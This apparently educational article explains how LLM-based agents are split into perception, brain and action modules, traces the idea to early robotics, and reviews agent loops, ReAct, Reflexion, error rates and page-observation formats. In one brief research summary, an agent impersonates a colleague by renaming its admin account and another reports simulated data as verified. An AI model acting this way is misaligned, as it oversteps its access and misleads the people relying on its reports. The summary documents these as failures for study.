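# Perception, Brain and Action: How LLM-Based Agents Are Divided into Parts, and How the Division Structures Multi-Agent Workflows

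## What an LLM-based agent is, and where the three-part scheme came from

An LLM-based agent is a computer system in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly observes an environment, decides what to do and acts on that environment in pursuit of a goal. The environment might be a website, a code repository, a game or a physical room. Many descriptions divide these agents into three parts. A perception module turns the environment into input the model can use. The "brain", which consists of the language model and the memory it draws on, reasons and plans. An action module carries out the model's decisions. The parts run in a loop, so the result of one action feeds into the next observation.

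The division is much older than language models. Roboticists built machines along similar lines from the 1960s on, and in the 1980s they argued about whether that had been a mistake.

### What a language model does by itself

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes language models as, strictly speaking, conditional probability models of this kind. During training, the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) come to encode a great deal of knowledge, including grammar, everyday facts, medicine and programming. The parameters normally stay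 fixed when the model is in use.

A model keeps no record of its last conversation. Chat software makes it seem to remember by sending the earlier conversation back with every new message. If a user asks about the weather in Shanghai and then types "And tomorrow?", the model can interpret the second question only because the software has included the first in its input. This works until the text outgrows the context window, the most text and images that a model can take into account at once. The problem is worse for agents, which accumulate observations and actions as well as conversation. Xi and colleagues describe agents that append their whole history to each new input, and warn that the system may cut off part of it when it grows too long. The model then works without the missing part unless other software saves it and puts it back.

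The output is just as limited, since a model can write "I have sent the email" without sending anything. Turning the model into an agent requires software that puts a description of the environment into the model's input, finds any request for action in the reply, executes it, and returns the result to the model for another round. This software is usually called the harness, and it includes the prompts, the tools, the handling of memory and the code that runs the loop. The same model can run in one harness that lets it edit files and in another that only lets it chat.

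### Sensors, actuators and a table of actions

Computer scientists defined "agent" long before LLM-based agents existed. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A human has eyes as sensors and hands as actuators, and a robot has cameras and motors. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by displaying output on a screen, writing files and sending packets.

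They define a percept as the agent's input at one instant, and the percept sequence as everything it has perceived so far. The agent function maps every possible percept sequence to an action. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is in and whether there is dirt there, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One possible agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. A table of this function pairs "A, clean" with "move right", "A, dirty" with "suck", and so on for longer percept sequences.

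Nearly anything fits this definition, including an LLM-based agent. Russell and Norvig note that even a pocket calculator could be called an agent that chooses to display "4" after the percepts "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand a calculator. They intend the notion as a tool for analysis, not as a test that sorts the world into agents and everything else. In an LLM-based agent, the history that the harness sends to the model corresponds to the percept sequence. However, the textbook agent may base its choice on everything it has ever perceived, whereas the language model has only what the harness has kept in the context window.

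### Agents that plan and agents that react

The textbook definition doesn't specify how an agent gets from sensor to actuator. For a long time, the leading answer was symbolic. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey that shares its main title with the textbook chapter, defines a deliberative agent as one that contains an explicit symbolic model of the world and makes decisions by logical or near-logical reasoning over that model.

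The classic case is Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, calls the robot's model of the world the heart of its software. The model consisted largely of statements in formal logic, such as "at(robot, 6.2, 10)" for the robot's position and "doorstatus(d1, open)" for a door. A planning program named STRIPS took these statements, a goal and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and found a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. If the goal was to have a box in the next room, STRIPS would look for an action with that effect, such as pushing the box through the door. Because pushing requires the robot to be beside the box, it would then look for an action that would bring the robot there.

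All this depended on a simplified environment. Shakey operated in half a dozen rooms containing large geometric blocks, which the team had painted so that the camera could detect their edges and the rangefinder still received enough reflected light. The floor tiles had no visible markings. The team concluded that its first step towards general machine vision had been "very small indeed". Wooldridge and Jennings later named the two difficulties. The transduction problem is to translate the real world into an accurate symbolic description in time for the description to be useful. The representation and reasoning problem is to store such information and draw conclusions from it, again in time. In 1995 they judged that most researchers would consider neither problem anywhere near solved.

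By the mid-1980s roboticists had a standard design called sense-plan-act. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes its three parts. A sensing system turns raw sensor data into a world model, a planner turns the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system generates the actions that the plan prescribes. Information flows one way, from sensors to motors. Executing a plan resembled running a computer program, and researchers thought it too easy to be interesting.

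The world could change while the planner was working, so that the plan was out of date before the robot moved. If one step turned out differently than expected, the robot would carry on with the remaining steps even though they no longer suited the situation. Gat mentions a nickname for the result, "running researcher syndrome", in which a researcher chases the robot to hit the emergency stop. Shakey itself did somewhat better than this. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective to which members of the original team contributed, describes a top layer of software that monitored each plan as the robot carried it out, detected when something had gone wrong and replanned from that point. The pure one-way pipeline is therefore a simplification even of its most famous ancestor. The loop in an LLM-based agent routinely supplies the feedback that Shakey's builders had to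 add.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed a more drastic solution in 1986. He objected to dividing a robot into one perception stage, one planning stage and one action stage that together had to serve everything the robot might do. His "subsumption" design instead used layers, each responsible for a complete behaviour such as avoiding obstacles. Each layer was a small network of simple machines that passed signals along wires, and one layer could override a signal in another. The design had no central world model and no plan. This school's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot that keeps looking at its surroundings does not need to remember them. Wooldridge and Jennings use the term "reactive" for architectures that have no central symbolic model and do not use complex symbolic reasoning.

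At first, Brooks's robots sped around the laboratory without bumping into things while the planning robots were still computing. Then progress stalled. The most ambitious of the subsumption robots, Herbert, was built to find and fetch soda cans in an office, but Gat found no record that it ever completed the whole task without a fault. Engineers who tried the design complained that the upper layers interfered with the internal workings of the lower ones, so a small change could force them to redesign the whole controller. Robots without memory also lost track of a wall if their sonar briefly missed it because the echo bounced away at an angle.

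Gat had a stake in this argument because he had designed one of the successor systems, but the diagnosis is persuasive. Stored information causes errors when it no longer matches the world, and a robot that stores nothing depends entirely on its sensors. Around 1990, several groups independently arrived at the same compromise. A fast controller connects sensors to motors and keeps almost no memory, a sequencer that remembers the recent past chooses which behaviour to run, and a slow planner works alongside them and makes predictions. These layers divide a robot by speed and memory rather than into perception, brain and action.

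### The scheme of Xi and colleagues

In September 2023 Xi and colleagues proposed a general framework for agents built around a language model. They argued that such agents could combine the strengths of two older types, symbolic and reactive agents. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps gave it reasoning comparable to a symbolic agent's, and feedback from the environment let it adjust as a reactive agent does. They also saw an advantage over reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. That method had produced the Go-playing program AlphaGo, but it needed long training and carried over poorly to new tasks.

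The framework divides an agent into perception, brain and action. Perception converts information from the environment into a representation the model can use, and it extends the agent's input from text alone to images, sound and possibly touch. The brain handles knowledge, memory, reasoning and planning. Action covers text output, tool use and physical movement. The agent repeats this sequence, so it keeps getting feedback.

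Xi and colleagues illustrate the three parts with an example in which a person asks whether it will rain. The perception module converts the request into a form the language model can process. The brain reasons from the current weather and weather reports online. The action module then answers and hands the person an umbrella.

The weather reports are on the internet, so the agent has to fetch them, which is an action, and then take in the result through perception. A real system would therefore need at least two passes through the loop, where the example shows one. The person never asks for an umbrella, so the agent also has to infer from a question about rain that they may be going out and would like to stay dry. Xi and colleagues say that implied meanings were still a serious challenge for the models of the time. Handing over the umbrella takes a robot body, since an ordinary software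 agent could at most say where the umbrella is.

Xi and colleagues argue that a language model is suited to be the brain because it has the potential for each of the four properties that Wooldridge and Jennings used to characterise agents in 1995, though the strength of the evidence varied a lot.

Social ability, meaning interaction with other agents and with people, was the best supported. Models already conversed fluently in many languages, and a prompt was enough to make one play a given role in a group. Autonomy means operating without direct human intervention. Models could carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, but sustained independent work was a further step. For that, Xi and colleagues cite Auto-GPT, a program that gave a model a task and a set of tools and let it plan for itself, as a sign of "significant potential".

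The case for reactivity was weaker still. Wooldridge and Jennings require an agent to perceive its environment and respond to changes in good time. A plain language model perceives only text, so the case rested on experiments that attached image and sound inputs, tools and robot bodies. Xi and colleagues also admit that even when these additions work, the model responds more slowly because it has to write out its intention as text before any other software can act on it. They reply that people also think before they act, which is true but would not have persuaded Brooks.

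The hardest property to establish was pro-activeness, which means pursuing goals on one's own initiative. By 2023 it was well documented that models reason better after an instruction such as "let's think step by step", and that they can break a task into smaller ones. But in those cases a person supplies the goal and the prompt. Xi and colleagues concede that a system built to predict the next token may, intuitively, have no intentions or desires. They cite experiments in which models formed internal representations of such states, but also report the opposing view that current language modelling is incompatible with intentional action. An agent can pursue a goal in the practical sense without this dispute being settled. A later guide, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, lists choosing tools, recovering from errors and persisting until the goal is reached among the things that make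 agents powerful, and none of these depends on whether the model has desires.

The word "brain" is an analogy, and Xi and colleagues likewise compare the other modules to eyes, ears and limbs. The analogy can mislead because a person's memories are in the brain, whereas much of what the scheme assigns to an agent's brain is ordinary software. This software might be a file of notes, a database, or a program that selects which old messages to put back into the input. Xi and colleagues say that builders can tailor the scheme and that "not every specific component will be used in all studies". For example, an agent that works entirely in text may need almost no perception. Other writers divide agents differently.

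### Agents, chatbots and fixed workflows

Wooldridge and Jennings reported a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. The word still had no agreed definition in December 2024, when Willison complained in *Building effective agents* that most people who use it assume everyone else shares their definition. He praised a post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic as an exception. Schluntz and Zhang distinguish workflows, in which programmers connect language models in a predefined pattern, from agents, in which the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

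A question about the weather shows how a plain chatbot, a fixed workflow and an agent differ. The chatbot answers with a sentence about umbrellas and stops. It cannot check a forecast, and any action is left to the person. In a fixed workflow, a programmer might write code that fetches the forecast every morning at seven, has a model summarize it in one line, and sends that line to the user's phone. The model cannot ask for a second forecast when the first looks wrong, because the code doesn't allow for it. An agent receives the question along with some tools. It might request a forecast, get one for the wrong city, look up where the user is and try again. The model chooses each step after receiving the result of the previous one.

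Many products fall between a fixed workflow and an agent. A chatbot is a small agent while it searches the web, reads the results and decides to search again, and a workflow can include an agent as one of its stages. The difference matters to whoever is responsible for the system, because a programmer can list every path through a fixed workflow before it runs, while an agent's path depends on what the model chooses during the run.

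## The loop from observation to action and back

What the model chooses at each point in a run depends on what the environment has sent back. One pass through the loop is called a step. The harness sends the model a new observation, such as the text of the web page that is currently open, along with what it has kept from earlier steps. The model writes some reasoning and requests an action, and the harness executes it and records the result for the next step. In pseudocode:

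```
memory = instructions + the user's task
thought, feedback = nothing yet

repeat at most 50 times:
    observation = perceive(environment)
    memory = update(memory, observation, thought, feedback)
    thought = model writes reasoning, given memory and observation
    action = model picks an action, given thought and memory
    if action is "finish": stop and report to the user
    feedback = execute(action, environment)
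```

The limit of 50 is arbitrary, but without some limit the loop would end only when the model picks "finish". The model usually writes the thought and the action in a single reply, so each step takes one call to the model.

### The loop in symbols

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, put the same loop into mathematical notation. Slightly simplified, it reads:

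```
O(t) = Φ(S(t))
M(t) = μ(M(t−1), O(t), Z(t−1), E(t−1))
Z(t) ~ P(Z | M(t), O(t))
A(t) ~ π(A | Z(t), M(t))
S(t+1) = Env(S(t), A(t)), which also produces E(t)
```

The letter t counts steps, and the other symbols have these meanings:

- S is the state of the environment. For a billing site, this includes every record in the database and whatever other users are changing at that moment.
- O is the observation, and Φ (phi) is the perception module that produces it from the state.
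- M is the agent's memory. The update rule μ (mu) combines the old memory with the new observation, the previous reasoning and the previous feedback. It may also fetch stored documents or drop old material.
- Z is the reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before it acts. P is the probability distribution that the model assigns to possible traces.
- A is the action. The policy π (pi) gives the probability of each possible action, given the reasoning and the memory.
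- E is the feedback from executing the action, such as an error message or a confirmation. Env stands for the environment's response.

The sign "~" means that software draws the value at random from a distribution, so two runs with identical input can diverge at the first step.

This is a version of a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only O, not the whole state. In tic-tac-toe the board shows everything, so a player could forget every earlier move and still play perfectly. An agent on a billing site sees one page at a time and has to remember the others, which is why the notation includes M.

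A standard decision process includes a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. This notation has no reward and no symbol for the goal. The user's request is part of the text in M, and the equations don't specify when the task is done, so the model has to determine that. The notation also treats the observation as part of the state, which is slightly inaccurate because the state may have changed since, for example, a page loaded a minute ago.

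### An invented run: the unpaid invoices

Suppose a user asks an agent to "find the unpaid invoices over €500 in the billing site and email the list to finance". The agent uses the site through a browser and sends email with a separate tool. The run below is hypothetical.

| Step | What the model receives | What the model emits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task, a list of tools, and the site's home page with links to Invoices, Customers and Settings | Thought: the invoices should be under "Invoices". Action: click "Invoices" |
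| 2 | Feedback: click executed. Page: rows 1–25 of 140 invoices, paid and unpaid, with a status filter | Thought: only the unpaid ones matter. Action: set the filter to "Unpaid" |
| 3 | Feedback: filter set. Page: rows 1–25 of 31 unpaid invoices, four of them over €500 | Thought: the four invoice numbers and amounts, and a note that six rows remain. Action: click "Next page" |
| 4 | Feedback: click executed. Page: rows 26–31, two of them over €500 | Thought: these two and the earlier four make six. Action: email the six invoices to finance |
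| 5 | Feedback: the mail server accepted the message. Page: still rows 26–31 | Thought: the list has gone out. Action: finish and report to the user |

From step 2 on, the model also receives the record of the earlier steps. Step 4 needs this record because the first four invoices are no longer on the page. If the harness had trimmed them from the record, the model could have sent a list of only two invoices.

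At step 3 the four invoices look like a complete answer, and only the small text "of 31" shows that they aren't. Other parts of the state never appear. If a customer pays while the agent is on the second page, the emailed list will be wrong when it arrives. At step 5 the page hasn't changed, so the only evidence that the email went out is the feedback E. E shows only that a server accepted the message, and the address could still be wrong.

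### Open loop and closed loop

Engineers call a control system open-loop if it acts without checking the results, and closed-loop if the results affect what it does next. A garden sprinkler on a timer is open-loop and will run in the rain, whereas one with a moisture sensor is closed-loop.

In an open-loop agent, the model writes the whole sequence of actions at the start, and the harness executes it without returning new observations to the model. For the invoices, the plan might be to open the list, set the filter and email every row over €500. The model writes this plan from the home page alone, which doesn't show that the list runs to a second page. Finance would get four invoices instead of six, with no error message. The sense-plan-act robots of the 1980s had the same weakness.

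The open loop needs only one model call, where the run above needed five, and it lets a person read the whole plan before anything happens. For predictable work, such as renaming a folder of files, checking after every action mostly adds model calls. Builders can compromise by having the agent take a few actions between observations.

Even when an agent observes after every action, the loop is closed only if the observation influences the next action, and in practice it often doesn't.

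### ReAct: reasoning between actions

Much of today's practice goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which combined two lines of research. In the first, chain-of-thought prompting, a model wrote out its reasoning before answering but couldn't look anything up. In the second, models chose actions with little or no written reasoning. ReAct (short for "reasoning" and "acting") adds language to the set of possible actions. A "thought" is an action that only adds text to the context from which the model picks its next move. It changes nothing in the environment and returns no observation.

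Yao and colleagues tested this with PaLM-540B, a Google model, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as finding a lamp and examining an object under it, the agent solved 71% of 134 games with its best set of examples, compared with 45% for the best version without thoughts. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded 40.0% of the time with thoughts and 30.1% without, while human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time.

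In both comparisons, the version without thoughts also received an observation after every action. The experiments therefore measure how much written reasoning adds to a closed loop, but not the effect of the loop itself.

The question-answering tests come closer to that, because they include a model that reasons without looking anything up. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored slightly lower than pure reasoning (27.4% against 29.4%). On a test of checking factual claims, it scored higher (60.9% against 56.3%). In a sample of HotpotQA runs that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of pure reasoning's failures and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors and 23% came from unhelpful search results. The reasoning errors often involved an agent repeating the same thoughts and actions in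 a loop.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problems, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, also affected the results.

This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting method, but the method matters less than it did. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a shift towards models with built-in reasoning, which developers can adjust by setting a reasoning budget. Such models don't need examples to show them how to reason before acting. But many agents that operate graphical interfaces still use ReAct's sequence of thought, action and observation.

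### Reflexion: written self-criticism

A ReAct agent that fails a task starts its next attempt with no record of what went wrong. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an evaluator scores each attempt, and after a failure a model writes a note about the mistake. The harness then resets the environment and starts again with the note in the agent's context. It keeps at most the last three notes.

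In one ALFWorld game the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then went to desk 2 and twice tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. The note advised finding the lamp before the mug next time and recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt the agent went straight to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, and switched on the lamp, so the note helped by recording the lamp's location, not by advising a different order.

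With up to twelve rounds of retries, the Reflexion agent solved 130 of the 134 games, while a version that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Reflexion scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

In the programming experiments, self-criticism helped when it was based on reliable evidence. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Writing tests, running them and reflecting on the results raised this to 68%. Running tests without the written reflection left it at 60%, and reflecting without tests lowered it to 52%, apparently because the model kept editing code that was already correct. On a different set of Python problems, the tests that the model wrote often passed faulty code, and Reflexion did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone.

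The method had other limits. In WebShop, the agent showed no improvement after four rounds, and Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment. The method also requires an environment that can be reset, which is possible in a game but not after an email has been sent. In more recent versions, the criticism happens during the run. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a Reflexion agent whose evaluator scores the run after every action, so a note can affect the next step.

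### How errors accumulate

Suppose each step of a task goes right 95% of the time, the task takes 20 steps, and a single wrong step ruins it. The chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 100 steps, it is about 0.6%.

Now suppose that the agent notices and undoes half of its errors. The chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps without one rises to about 60%. Most of the benefit of a closed loop comes from correcting errors this way. Repairs take extra steps, which can go wrong too, but if each repair takes two steps, the chance of finishing is still about 59%.

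Half is a reasonable guess. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors recorded while agents used desktop applications and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help. Recovery typically took two steps on desktop tasks and three on the web, though one took 78. The recovery rate was 55% for desktop tasks but only 33% for web tasks, which a different agent and model performed. The example above gives about 50% instead of 60% with the web rate, and about 71% with the 66% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached on desktop tasks. Newer models may well do better.

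The probability of success is generally (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the error rate per step and N is the number of steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that this formula requires errors at different steps to be independent and the result to be correct only if every step is correct. Real agents meet neither condition. The second fails because some errors are harmless. Duan and colleagues found that agents still completed about 21% of the tasks in which they recovered from none of their errors.

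The independence condition fails because steps share causes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a coin example in which two steps each succeed half the time. Multiplying their probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed. If both succeed exactly when the same coin lands heads, the true chance is 50%. If the first needs heads and the second needs tails, it is zero.

For agents, too, the dependence can make long runs succeed more or less often than the formula predicts. A model that has understood the task tends to get many steps right together, which raises the success rate. But an early mistake can make later ones more likely. If the agent in the invoice example had failed to set the filter to "Unpaid", it would have read the wrong rows, added up the wrong list and sent the wrong email. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests that long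 runs fail faster than a constant error rate implies because most agents have limited ability to detect and reverse early errors. The formula helps show why small improvements per step matter so much, but it does not reliably predict how often a particular agent will succeed.

### Running the same task again

The same multiplication can apply to whole runs. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines pass^k as the probability that an agent succeeds at a task on all k attempts. If the attempts were independent, pass^k would equal the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k.

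*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows how far off that can be. An agent running on a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each and succeeded in 19.3% of the attempts. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, it would pass all five attempts on fewer than one task in a thousand. It did so on 12 of the 87, or 13.8%. It failed every attempt on 63 tasks and had mixed results on the other 12, so it was unreliable on half of the 24 tasks it solved at least once.

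Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over two years and concluded that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their overall reliability score combines consistency across runs, robustness to small changes in the task, and an agent's ability to predict its own failures, so it can stay flat even if one of these improves.

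A later, narrower test is more encouraging. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents that diagnose the causes of faults each attempted every case three times. Replacing a weaker model with a stronger one raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved on some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. In that setting the stronger model mainly improved reliability, though the comparison covers only two models and one kind of work.

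In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that agents given the same task repeatedly tended to call the same tools in the same order but filled in the details of the calls differently. Variation in these details had no significant relation to success, but variation in the choice and order of tools was associated with lower accuracy. Where tool choice and order were stable, 90.2% of the results were correct, compared with 61.2% where they varied.

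### When the agent misses the feedback

Feedback can reach the agent and still make no difference. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied eight agents on three Android apps and three websites. It grouped screens by function, so that the product pages for a phone and a lamp count as the same state, and recorded where the agents failed. On average, 20% of the states accounted for 60.4% of the failures.

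Zhang and colleagues then sorted the failures at these trouble spots by hand. In the largest group, 28.7%, the agent failed to recognise whether the task was finished. For example, it might reach the final screen and keep clicking. In another 27.3%, it missed a change that its own action had caused or wrongly assumed that no further action was needed. In 18.2%, it carried out only part of an instruction that had several conditions. These are shares of the failures at the trouble spots, so they don't show how often each problem occurs overall. The agents ran on open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, which are weaker than the best commercial models.

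The two most common failures could easily occur in the invoice task. The list of unpaid invoices may look much like the full list, so an agent that misses the change might click the filter again and switch it off. The page also looks the same after the email is sent, so an agent that relies on the page and overlooks the mail server's reply might send the list a second time.

Extra advice helped only when it was limited to the trouble spots. Zhang and colleagues had another model check whether the task was already complete and then suggest the next sub-goal. The share of correct steps rose by 2.8 percentage points when they did this only at the trouble spots, but fell by 3.2 points when they did it everywhere. The gain from targeted advice shrank to 1.9 points when they identified the trouble spots from one set of runs and tested on another.

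Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against an agent's mistaken belief before the run failed. In 41 of the 68, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on regardless. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents that did change course typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

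These results don't necessarily contradict the 52% recovery rate that Duan and colleagues found, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, which leaves out every run that an agent rescued. Their figures therefore don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. They also used a language model to label the runs and have not yet checked its labels against human annotations.

Wang and colleagues describe one run that combines most of these problems. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The agent received an observation after every action, as designed, and two of them had shown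 evidence of the mistake, but none changed what it did.

A simple rule in the harness could have ended this run much earlier. Reflexion used such a rule in 2023. An attempt counted as a failure if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. This kind of rule detects when an agent is stuck, but it cannot determine whether the task is finished or how to get unstuck.

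A person can often correct an agent that is failing at a task. In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a system that displays the agent's plan, flags a lack of progress and lets the user correct the remaining steps without starting over. They ran 38 difficult tasks without human help, and 26 fell short. When they repeated those 26 with an expert supervising, 23 went better and 17 of these succeeded completely, with an average of about two corrections per task. Some would probably have gone better on a second try anyway, since results vary so much from run to run. In an earlier study with six users, most had trouble judging whether the agent was making progress, especially when repeated actions barely changed the screen.

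## Perception: turning the environment into model input

The perception module, written Φ in the loop, is whatever part of an agent produces the observation the model receives. Xi and colleagues stress the senses it adds to text. But by this definition, even a text-only agent has a perception module, because something has to determine which text reaches the model and in what form.

For example, software can deliver the same web page to a model in several ways. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on telling web agents apart by the traces they leave, sorts agents by whether they work mainly from screenshots, the page's source or its accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a structured list of the elements on the screen that browsers produce for assistive software such as screen readers.

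### One invoice page in four forms

In the invoice example, one page lists rows 1–25 of 31 unpaid invoices and has a button for the next page. Suppose the site prints the word "Unpaid" in red once an invoice is overdue.

The browser receives the page as HTML, runs the site's scripts and holds the result in memory as a tree of elements, the Document Object Model (DOM). A harness can write this tree out as text. One row and the controls below the table might look like this:

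```
<tr class="inv-row" data-row="7">
  <td><a href="/invoices/20417">INV-20417</a></td>
  <td>Marlow Print</td>
  <td class="num">€1,240.00</td>
  <td><span class="pill pill-red">Unpaid</span></td>
</tr>
...
<div class="pager">
  <span class="muted">1–25 of 31</span>
  <button aria-label="Next page"><svg ...></svg></button>
</div>
```

The page source keeps almost everything, including rows below the edge of the screen, the address behind each link, and the class name "pill-red", from which a model might guess that something is urgent. It loses the layout, so a model would struggle to tell that one box covers another. It is also long. The row takes about 190 characters, so at four characters to a token, 25 such rows take about 1,200 tokens, and a real page adds menus, scripts and styling.

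To build the accessibility tree, the browser goes through the same elements, keeps those relevant to a screen reader, and gives each one a role and a name. The harness then numbers the elements and prints them line by line. The format below follows *TimeWarp* (2026), which shows an early version of Wikipedia's home page as HTML, tree and screenshot.

```
[61] row
  [62] link 'INV-20417', clickable
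  StaticText 'Marlow Print'
  StaticText '€1,240.00'
  StaticText 'Unpaid'
...
[140] StaticText '1–25 of 31'
[141] button 'Next page', clickable
```

The row now takes about 105 characters, and the model can answer "click 141" without knowing where the button is. However, the row no longer includes the color red. The button shows only an arrow, so it would have no name in the tree if a programmer had not labeled it "Next page". *Region4Web* (2026), a method that groups a tree's elements into regions, works less well on pages that draw their content on a canvas, because the tree contains little of that content. *Tactile* (2026), which argues for using the tree first and vision as a fallback, lists remote desktops, media timelines and controls that consist only of an image as other difficult cases.

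A screenshot shows what the browser has drawn in its window. It keeps the red lettering, the icons and the layout, but omits everything outside the window. If only 14 rows fit, the other 11 and the line "1–25 of 31" are missing until the agent scrolls. A screenshot also has no element numbers, so to click a button the model has to give a position that falls on it, such as 1184 pixels across and 742 down.

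The number of tokens a screenshot uses depends on its size, not on how much the page contains, so a screenshot can use fewer tokens than text. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, cites the screenshot-based agent Aguvis, which takes in 1,196 tokens per step, compared with roughly 4,000 to 6,000 for agents that work from text.

The last form is a screenshot with numbered marks, usually called Set-of-Marks. The harness looks up the position of each clickable element, draws a numbered box around it, and records which number belongs to which element. If the next-page button is number 27, the model answers "click 27". The marked screenshot uses about as many tokens as a plain one of the same size. But the boxes can cover text, a table with 25 linked rows gets at least 25 boxes, and the model cannot click where there is no box.

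### The same tasks under different views

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of form matters. It contains 2,910 short tasks, 30 for each of 97 kinds of interface component, such as date pickers, sliders and sortable tables. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the specifications and Claude Code built the pages. A person then did every task twice to remove broken tasks and provide a human reference, which averaged 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task.

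One task closely resembles the invoice example. A page contains three similar small tables, "Orders", "Invoices" and "Payouts". The agent has to set the payment status to "Late" and the currency to "EUR" in the invoices table, then click that table's "Apply" button. A program checks the final state of the page, so choosing the right filters without applying them counts as a failure.

Guan and colleagues ran six general models on every task in four settings, with at most 20 steps per task:

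- **Tree:** a screenshot plus the text of the accessibility tree. The model acts on numbered elements.
- **Marks:** a screenshot with numbered marks. The model again acts on numbered elements.
- **Screenshot only:** a bare screenshot. The model acts by giving coordinates.
- **Browser-Use:** a separate open-source harness that combines screenshots with information from the DOM and allows up to four actions per turn. It isn't directly comparable with the other three, which share a harness.

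The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Tree | Marks | Screenshot only | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 78.8 |

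A seventh model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, is a small model trained to operate interfaces. It ran only from screenshots, in its own harness, and solved 12.6%.

GPT-5 mini lost 34 percentage points when it had to work from the bare screenshot. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 6.8 points higher with the bare screenshot than with the marks (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.3). It also scored 2.3 points higher than with the tree, but that small difference comes from a single run of each setting. Testing only one of these models would therefore mislead a builder about whether agents in general need structured input.

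GPT-5.4 solved slightly fewer tasks in the tree setting than in the screenshot setting, which is odd because the tree setting also includes the screenshot. The extra text may have distracted GPT-5.4, or the model may have been better at clicking on a position than at picking an element by number. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the observation and the action space change together. For the same reason, it can't show whether GPT-5 mini's fall came from failing to identify the right button or from clicking beside it. A test that supplied the tree but required coordinates would help to tell these explanations apart.

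Which view worked better also depended on how cluttered the page was. On uncluttered pages, GPT-5.4 solved 86.1% of tasks with screenshots and 81.6% with the tree. On moderately cluttered pages, it solved 72.6% with screenshots and 82.3% with the tree. About 60% of the tasks have no clutter, so GPT-5.4's better overall result with screenshots partly reflects the benchmark's mix of pages. Averaged over the models, moderate clutter lowered the success rate by 14.3 points with screenshots and 0.2 points with the tree.

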